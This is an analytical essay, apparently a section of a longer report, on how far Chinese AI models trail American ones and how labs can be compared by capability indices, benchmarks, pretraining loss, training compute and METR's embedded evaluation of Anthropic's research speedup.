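When progress stalls, a small gap in scores can mean a lag of many months. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score rose by only 0.3 points on Epoch AI's scale. A lab whose model scored slightly below the best American model in early 2024 was therefore also slightly below GPT-4, released about a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, which was the longest lag in its comparison of the two countries.

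### Why the same gap can be four months or six

A quick way to convert a gap in points into months is to divide it by the average pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. At 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, that gap would be about 6.4 months. But the same study reported an average lag of four months, which Epoch calculated by comparing the dates when closed and open models reached the same score.

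Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that one model has caught up with another. Every ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each. It counts an open model as matching an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. A closed model can therefore have a clearly higher score and still count as matched, which pairs the open model with a more recent closed model and shortens the lag. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 from division.

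The 5% rule is useful for finding the most recent model that the open one could plausibly have matched, but it understates the most likely lag. It also tends to produce shorter lags for open models with fewer test results, because their scores are more uncertain, which makes it easier to count them as level with newer rivals.

The remaining 0.4 months is small enough that the uneven pace of releases could explain it. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose by about 1.4 points a month. At that pace, 8 points would take 5.8 months.

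The choice of rule matters even more for a single model. The table below applies four rules to V4 Pro on the day of its release, using the same Epoch AI scores. The first three rules count the time since the last day the best American model met the condition.

| Rule | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|
| Best American score no higher than V4 Pro's | 8.6 months |
| Best American score at most 1 point higher | 6.6 months |
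| Best American score at most 2 points higher | 5.2 months |
| Vertical gap divided by 1.25 points a month | 10.0 months |

Epoch AI used the one-point allowance to compare the United States and China. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 1.05 points above V4 Pro. If it had scored 0.05 points lower, the one-point allowance would also have given 5.2 months.

Division gives the longest lag because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before V4 Pro came out, which widened the vertical gap to 12.5 points. Against the previous American leader, the gap would have been 9.3 points, or 7.4 months. OpenAI's release therefore added more than two and a half months to the result but didn't change when American labs had first reached V4 Pro's level. This makes date matching with a clearly stated rule the better guide to how far behind a model is. Division is useful mainly when someone reports only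 a gap in points.

Date matching is sensitive to when the lag is measured. The follower's lag grows by one day every day until it releases something better, and then drops. Someone can therefore make the lag look short by measuring it on the day of a major Chinese release, or long by measuring it the day before. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the lag over every day in the period.

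## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do measurements disagree?

Since 2023, the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI's capability index. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the top of the index in that time was American.

Figures from the second half of 2026 are harder to reconcile. They include 3%, 18 points, a couple of weeks, five months and nine months. Most come from test results, but the testers measured different things, and a few are opinions or forecasts.

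### Where the figures come from

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. Its first report on DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the company's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. The model was still weaker than GPT-5, and even the older Claude Opus 4, at multi-step hacking and software tasks. That report gave scores but did not estimate the lag in months. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged by about eight months.

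A week earlier, DeepSeek had estimated in its technical report that V4 was roughly three to six months behind the best models, as Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning with that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were 4.4 to 5.2 months old at the time.

Much bolder claims followed Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited results from Arena, a service that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. In his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert thought it had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.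 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), calculated a lag of about a month and a half on one index and about five months on another.

The 3% figure spread in October through articles such as China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). It comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. Bloomberg Intelligence had earlier reported gaps of 9% for May and 6% for June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar American lead of 2.7% and appears to compare Arena ratings.

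On December 8, the British institute's update, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that a Chinese model from October performed comparably to an American one from June on three simulated network attacks. The same day, the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

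| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Best models on its index, averaged over time | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| 2026 edition | Stanford HAI | Apparently Arena ratings | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations | V4, by its developer's own account | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro in five domains | About 8 months |
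| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on an unofficial ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in 观察者网 | V4.1 Flash on LiveBench | 3% |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro at simulated network attacks | About 4 months |
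| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in 虎嗅网 | MiniMax-M4 on its index | 18 points |

Two figures in circulation don't belong in the table. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said in China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months, but he named no test. The other figure, nine months, comes from the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which warns that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". That is the upper limit of a possible lag, so it shouldn't be compared with measured lags.

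### A developer's choice of benchmarks

Developers choose which results to publish when they release a model. By CAISI's reading, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro implied a lag of about two months, compared with eight on CAISI's own suite. Much of the difference came from three benchmarks that DeepSeek left out, which tested abstract reasoning, hacking and rewriting programs in another language. DeepSeek's own written estimate of the lag was longer than two months.

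Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 24 of the 35 as tests of images or agent work (many-step tasks that use tools). The 35 included no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and little serious mathematics.

Other testers then found large gaps in two of the missing areas, math and hacking. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. UK AISI and CAISI tested hacking by having models carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while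 the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

This doesn't prove that Moonshot hid its weak results, since a company that has worked mostly on coding will naturally test coding. But the announcement has the same effect on readers either way, and American developers' launch tables deserve the same suspicion.

### Leaked questions

When a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A developer can also train heavily on similar tasks without copying any question. Either way, the model's score overstates how well it would handle new tasks. Held-out benchmarks reduce the problem.

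CAISI's results for V4 Pro look at first like a case of contamination. The model was only 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, but 34 points behind on the held-out PortBench. However, the same evaluation included GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and its results were almost identical to V4 Pro's:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
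|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |
| V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

Both weaker models may have trained on the public questions. Or PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest, which could explain the results even if neither weaker model had seen the public questions. CAISI's numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A tester could find out by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and checking which models' scores fell most.

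The evidence about Kimi K3 is weaker. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought that the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that after correcting for this it was roughly what one would expect from a Chinese model of its size. He is an experienced user, but he didn't measure the difference.

When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October 2026, it raised the weight on tests with non-public questions or answers from 45% to 60%, according to 虎嗅网. It also made the tasks longer and harder. In one new test, in which models do research on their own, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Because the index became both less public and more difficult, the wider gap on the new version can't be attributed to contamination alone.

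Held-out questions also aren't equally secret from every developer. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on cloud chips, so it didn't have to send DeepSeek the questions. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. These evaluations contain no evidence that a developer misused the questions, but any leak this way would favor the American companies.

### Everyday usefulness or general ability

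scaling01's two estimates for Kimi K3 isolate the effect of the index better than any other comparison here, because they apply one rule to one model on one day. The rule is to find the American frontier models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3 and take their ages. On the Artificial Analysis index, these were Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier. That gives 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI they were GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, which gives 4.4 to 5.3 months.

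The ECI score was an unofficial estimate by scaling01, based on early results, some of which Moonshot had supplied. It was 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2, and more results could change it. Still, the lag on one index was more than three times the lag on the other.

The weights explain much of this. That summer, four benchmarks made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index (Artificial Analysis, 2026): professional work (20%), tasks at a computer's command line (16%), banking customer service (14%) and scientific programming (8%). Kimi K3 is strong at coding and agent work. Its weaknesses, including FrontierMath, affect its score more in Epoch AI's index, which also adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty.

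The same pattern had appeared in April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older, scored 53. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* concluded from these scores that the gap was under two months. Shortly afterward, CAISI published its estimate of eight months.

scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability. That seems right, and it suggests which one to use. A business choosing a model for office work and programming would care more about the first. A legislator who wants to know whether China could match the most advanced American models in science or mathematics would learn more from the second. For a specific danger such as hacking, neither is as good as a test of that skill.

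### Token limits and other choices of set-up

CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores. It thinks the likely causes are its instructions to the model, its token limits and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. So it isn't fair to compare CAISI's score for a Chinese model with the score an American developer reports for its own model. Comparing scores within CAISI's evaluation is fairer, because CAISI tested every model with the same limits and scaffolding.

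A shared set-up can still suit some models better than others. UK AISI said it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. But its token limit seems to have mattered little. AISI first gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 short hacking tasks. When it allowed 50 million on 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

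Safeguards also complicate the comparison. For the Kimi K3 tests, the two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards because the models would otherwise have refused many of the tasks. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities, and a hacker with an ordinary customer account would find a smaller gap, or none.

The measured gap also depends on how success is defined. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. China had caught up in whether a model could complete the attack at all, but was far behind in how often it succeeded.

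### What a gap of 3% means

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% is the 2.3-point gap between two LiveBench scores, divided by the higher score. It doesn't measure time, and this kind of percentage depends heavily on the benchmark. V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind, trailed GPT-5.5 by 3% on one of CAISI's math contests and by 44% on PortBench. A witness could therefore accurately cite either "3%" or "eight months" for the same model.

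The same arithmetic gives a very different result on the Artificial Analysis index. In late October, about three weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence's report, the best American model scored 58 on version 5 of the index and the best Chinese model scored 46, a gap of 21%. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, cautioned that such rankings change.

Percentages of Arena ratings are even less informative. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where only the difference between two players matters. Leaving ties aside, a model rated d points higher should win this share of votes:

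win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Arena's front-end coding ranking, where people judge web pages the models built, Kimi K3 was rated 1,679 and Claude Fable 5 1,631. The 48-point difference is 2.9% of Fable 5's rating and corresponds, under the rating formula, to a 57% win rate for Kimi K3. Because the scale's starting point is arbitrary, Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating, which would lower the percentage to 1.8% but leave the win rate at 57%.

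If Stanford HAI's 2.7% refers to Arena ratings, and those ratings were around 1,500, the American lead was about 40 points. People would then have preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a slim advantage, but voters often can't tell which of two answers to a hard scientific question is correct, so a model could be much better at science and still be rated only slightly higher.

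### An average, a trend or the latest model

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average over about three years, while the estimates for Kimi K3 describe a single release at the moment when the gap looked smallest. scaling01 also fitted trend lines to each country's best models, which raised the estimated lag from about 1.5 months to 2.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and from about 5.3 months to 6.1 on the ECI. If Kimi K3 marked a lasting change of pace, the trend lines would be a worse guide than the single-release estimates, but nobody could have known in July whether it did.

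These lags are all measured back to when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. A forward lag estimates how long a Chinese lab will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations in April 2026. The Chinese trend line reached Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after the model's launch. The forward lag is longer because it includes the latest American advance, but it is a forecast and could easily be wrong.

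The 11-month estimate may already be too long for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and performed about as well in AISI's tests as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI used to represent the frontier of closed models in June. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview at hacking, a Chinese lab took about six months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The test covered only three simulated networks, and neither model completed the hardest one.

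The autumn figures also seem to disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record low gap in early October. In December, 虎嗅网 reported that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had grown from 4 points in January to 18. But the January and December gaps are on different scales, because Artificial Analysis changed its test in between, releasing version 4.1 of the index in June, version 4.2 in September and version 5 on October 27. 虎嗅网 gives the new test as one of two reasons for the wider gap.

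The other reason is a burst of American releases in November. On version 5 alone, the best American score rose from 58 to 65 between late October and December 8, while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. The gap grew by half, from 12 points to 18. The lag in months cannot have grown by nearly as large a proportion, since it could increase by at most six weeks in that time.

### Objections to CAISI

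CAISI's estimate of eight months is the most prominent official one, and it has drawn criticism. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasted CAISI's chart, where the gap appears to widen, with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed roughly constant.

The two charts may be compatible. CAISI's scale has no ceiling, so a widening gap in points doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag, and CAISI described the American lead as roughly eight months across the whole trend. The Artificial Analysis index stops at 100, so the best models' scores get closer together as they improve.

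It is reasonable to suspect a political motive, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. It is less clear which result the department would prefer, since a large gap would suggest that the controls are working, while a small one could be used to argue for tightening them.

A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot rerun all of CAISI's tests, and the estimate depends on the ones they cannot rerun. Four benchmarks appear in both CAISI's December 2025 report, which included GPT-5, and its report on V4 Pro. V4 Pro did better on every one of them:

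| Benchmark | GPT-5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |

CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, which would make the scores less comparable. If they are comparable, GPT-5 must have done better on other benchmarks, because CAISI found the two models about equal overall. V4 Pro did poorly on the two held-out benchmarks and a hacking benchmark that CAISI had built. Someone who relied only on the four public benchmarks would have put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5 and estimated a lag shorter than eight months.

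CAISI can answer some of this criticism by noting that it committed to a benchmark suite in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. It has also promised to describe PortBench and its own statistical method more fully.

These answers help but leave gaps. A tester who commits in advance can still choose benchmarks on which Chinese models are known to be weak. GPQA-Diamond consists of short science questions, so reproducing that score does little to confirm the results of the multi-step software and hacking tests, where V4 Pro fell furthest behind. The best support for CAISI comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government and similarly placed V4 Pro just below GPT-5.

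### What the estimates agree on

American models lead on every broad measure here. Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding, but it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench when Bloomberg Intelligence reported its 3% figure.

Chinese models are months behind, and no measurement from 2026 supports a gap of years. Most estimates of general ability or hacking skill for models released in 2026 put the lag at four to eight months, and DeepSeek's own range overlaps with that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other groups' data, also puts open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. The much shorter lags come from an index weighted toward coding and agent work, or from rankings by popular preference.

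Chinese models also come closest on short questions with public answers and tend to fall further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. In UK AISI's hacking tests, for example, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven months behind on simulated network attacks. The institute considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks to test on.

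Estimates disagree on whether the lead is growing. In hacking, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and in December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". No one knows yet how long Chinese labs will take to match the general ability of the American models released in November.

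## How can labs be compared when their best models are unreleased?

CAISI, Epoch AI and other testers can usually measure only the models they can buy or download. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an unreleased model that was stronger than those it had released. A public ranking therefore compares what the labs have released, which can differ a good deal from what they have built.

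### Lags between labs on released models

Epoch AI's index can be used to compare individual labs as well as countries. The figures below come from an early 2026 calculation that treated the frontier as a straight line rising 1.25 points a month since April 2024 and converted each lab's distance from that line into months. A negative number means the lab was ahead of the line.

| Lab | Months behind at its closest | Months behind at its furthest |
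|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI (Elon Musk's lab) | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral (France) | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
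| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each went from their worst position to their best within a month, because one release removed most of its lag. The numbers may overstate some labs' capabilities. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than others do.

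The newest comparison comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published scores on the AECI, the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about the disclosure, gives 179.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it dates to November. Anthropic had passed 176.4 with Opus 5.5 in September, so comparing when each company reached that score puts OpenAI one to two months behind. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which could account for some of the difference.

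### How release delays distort a lead

Suppose two labs finish equally capable models on the same days, and both improve by 1.25 points a month. Lab A releases each model one month after finishing it, while Lab B tests each model for five months before releasing it. Judged by their public models, B appears to be four months and five points behind A, although the labs are level.

The general rule is:

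public lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

If Lab B were two months ahead, it would still look two months behind. A lab that starts holding its models back for longer will also seem to slow down, even if its research hasn't slowed. Postponing training, however, changes the true lag. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company would postpone training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

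Kaplan's chart shows how much a public ranking can miss. It includes three unreleased Anthropic models, compared here with Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale when he published the chart:

| Unreleased model (2026) | AECI score | Difference from Fable 5.2 (179.4) |
|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | −3.6 |
| September | 181.8 | +2.4 |
| November | 186.3 | +6.9 |

The unreleased model from September already scored higher than Fable 5.2. By November the difference was 6.9 points, or about five and a half months of progress at 15 points a year. But the unreleased models improved by 3.5 points a month between August and November. At that pace the newest was only about two months ahead of Fable 5.2, though three scores chosen by the company are weak evidence of a trend.

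OpenAI's unreleased model can't go in this table because Anthropic had no AECI score for it. So outsiders don't know which lab was ahead internally at the end of 2026. They can test the released models, but they can check the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models only if Anthropic releases those models, and by then it may have trained them further.

### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published another measure that covers unreleased models. It applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. A tester takes text the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens:

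loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which here is 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers by perplexity and gave the company's own figures. Loss on text from OpenAI's codebase was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased November model, so perplexity fell from about 2.5 to 2.1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through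 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It falls from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the best unreleased model.

These numbers don't show that Anthropic's models predict text better than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.6. A fair comparison would measure both labs' loss per character on the same unseen text.

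Comparisons within one lab are safer but also have problems. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published series may not correct for that. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this possible but unlikely.

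### Why equal loss can hide unequal ability

After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and training reinforces whatever produced good results. Pretraining loss takes no account of this stage. The scores in 机器之心's article show how much that matters:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
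| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Two labs could report identical losses while one was more than a year ahead. o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, or about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

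A developer can also manipulate the measure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company loses almost nothing by reporting a bad figure. It could make its AECI score look worse only by selling a weaker product or lying about it.

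Kaplan was worried that developers would evade a limit on loss, which OpenAI had proposed to slow development until safety methods improve. A company that wants Congress to think the American lead is fragile also has a reason to make its models look weak. One that wants to impress investors could make its models look stronger by picking test text that resembles their training data.

Anthropic has its own reason to resist a limit based on loss because, as Davidmanheim noted, its models would reach a naive limit on loss per token sooner than OpenAI's. Kaplan's point about RL is still sound, and the loss figures that best support it are OpenAI's.

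Outsiders can check very little of this. The pretrained versions of these models are secret, and so is the codebase OpenAI used to test its own. Publishing does at least put the labs at a disadvantage, because competitors learn where the labs stand, as Pachocki acknowledged.

### Anthropic's statement about training compute

On the same day as Kaplan's article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. California's and New York's AI laws both use 10^26 operations in defining a frontier model. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 30,000 H200 chips would need a little over three months to perform that many.

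The statement covers "most" models, so the largest may be exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) suggested that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than the stated figure. According to a clarification that backslashN cites, the figure includes reinforcement learning. It leaves out the experiments done to develop a model, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

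Outsiders can't confirm the number because labs keep their training compute secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish admitted Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures either. His belief that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers is therefore partly a guess about them.

The figure makes Anthropic look efficient, which is a reason for caution. But McCandlish used it to argue for a legal threshold of 10^25 operations, which he said might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The figure is also slightly awkward for Anthropic, which supports chip controls, because it suggests that a rival with good algorithms might need fewer chips than people had assumed. On balance, it seems more credible than a flattering claim with no downside for Anthropic.

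### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes estimates of how much its own models speed up its research. These estimates matter for judging which lab leads, because a lab whose AI does useful research could advance faster than its rivals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5. It also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Outsiders can check Todd's arithmetic but not the data he used, because only Anthropic can observe the work the data describe.

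*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining and RL, training compute, staffing and surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models at no charge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on data that Anthropic gave it.

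METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

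This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change of pace. The strongest evidence against that reading comes from models that outsiders can't test.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so the index could be mismeasuring its progress relative to theirs.

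"Twice as fast" compares Anthropic with its own past, so it isn't a claim about its lead over other labs. If OpenAI sped up by the same amount, the gap between them, measured in months, didn't change. Suppose instead that a rival started level with Anthropic and kept to the old pace while Anthropic doubled it. After six months, the rival would be where Anthropic was three months earlier, and it would need another six months to reach the level Anthropic had at that point.

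METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same one. METR could at least say which important kinds of evidence were missing.

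Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who accepts METR's estimate on trust has already taken that evidence into account and shouldn't count it again.

The visit also let METR compare a public statement by Anthropic with a private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

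The public wording wasn't false, since it was close to Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how near the threshold the company thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

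### Faster chips or better researchers?

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Research compute, which a lab uses for experiments, is another possible explanation. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips in 2026, they could test more ideas each month without any help from Claude.

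The objection is reasonable, because progress in algorithms depends partly on how many experiments a lab can run. METR saw more than it could publish and may have had good grounds for its guess. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much research compute matters. To do so, they would need monthly figures for research compute alongside the progress data, ideally from a period when only one of them rose.

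The cause of Anthropic's lead matters for forecasting how the lead will change, but not for measuring it today. A rival with enough money and a willing supplier can match an advantage in chips, while an advantage from stronger AI researchers could compound.

### Evaluators inside two labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with some of its employees' access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get such access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can redact some confidential material, and OpenAI can also request that an evaluator delay publication.

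METR is on both lists. If both labs allowed it, METR could run the same private tests on their unreleased models with the same limits and publish only the difference. This would be a much better comparison than separate loss curves or an index run by one of the labs. But OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, and neither company has promised such a comparison.

### Inside evidence from Chinese labs

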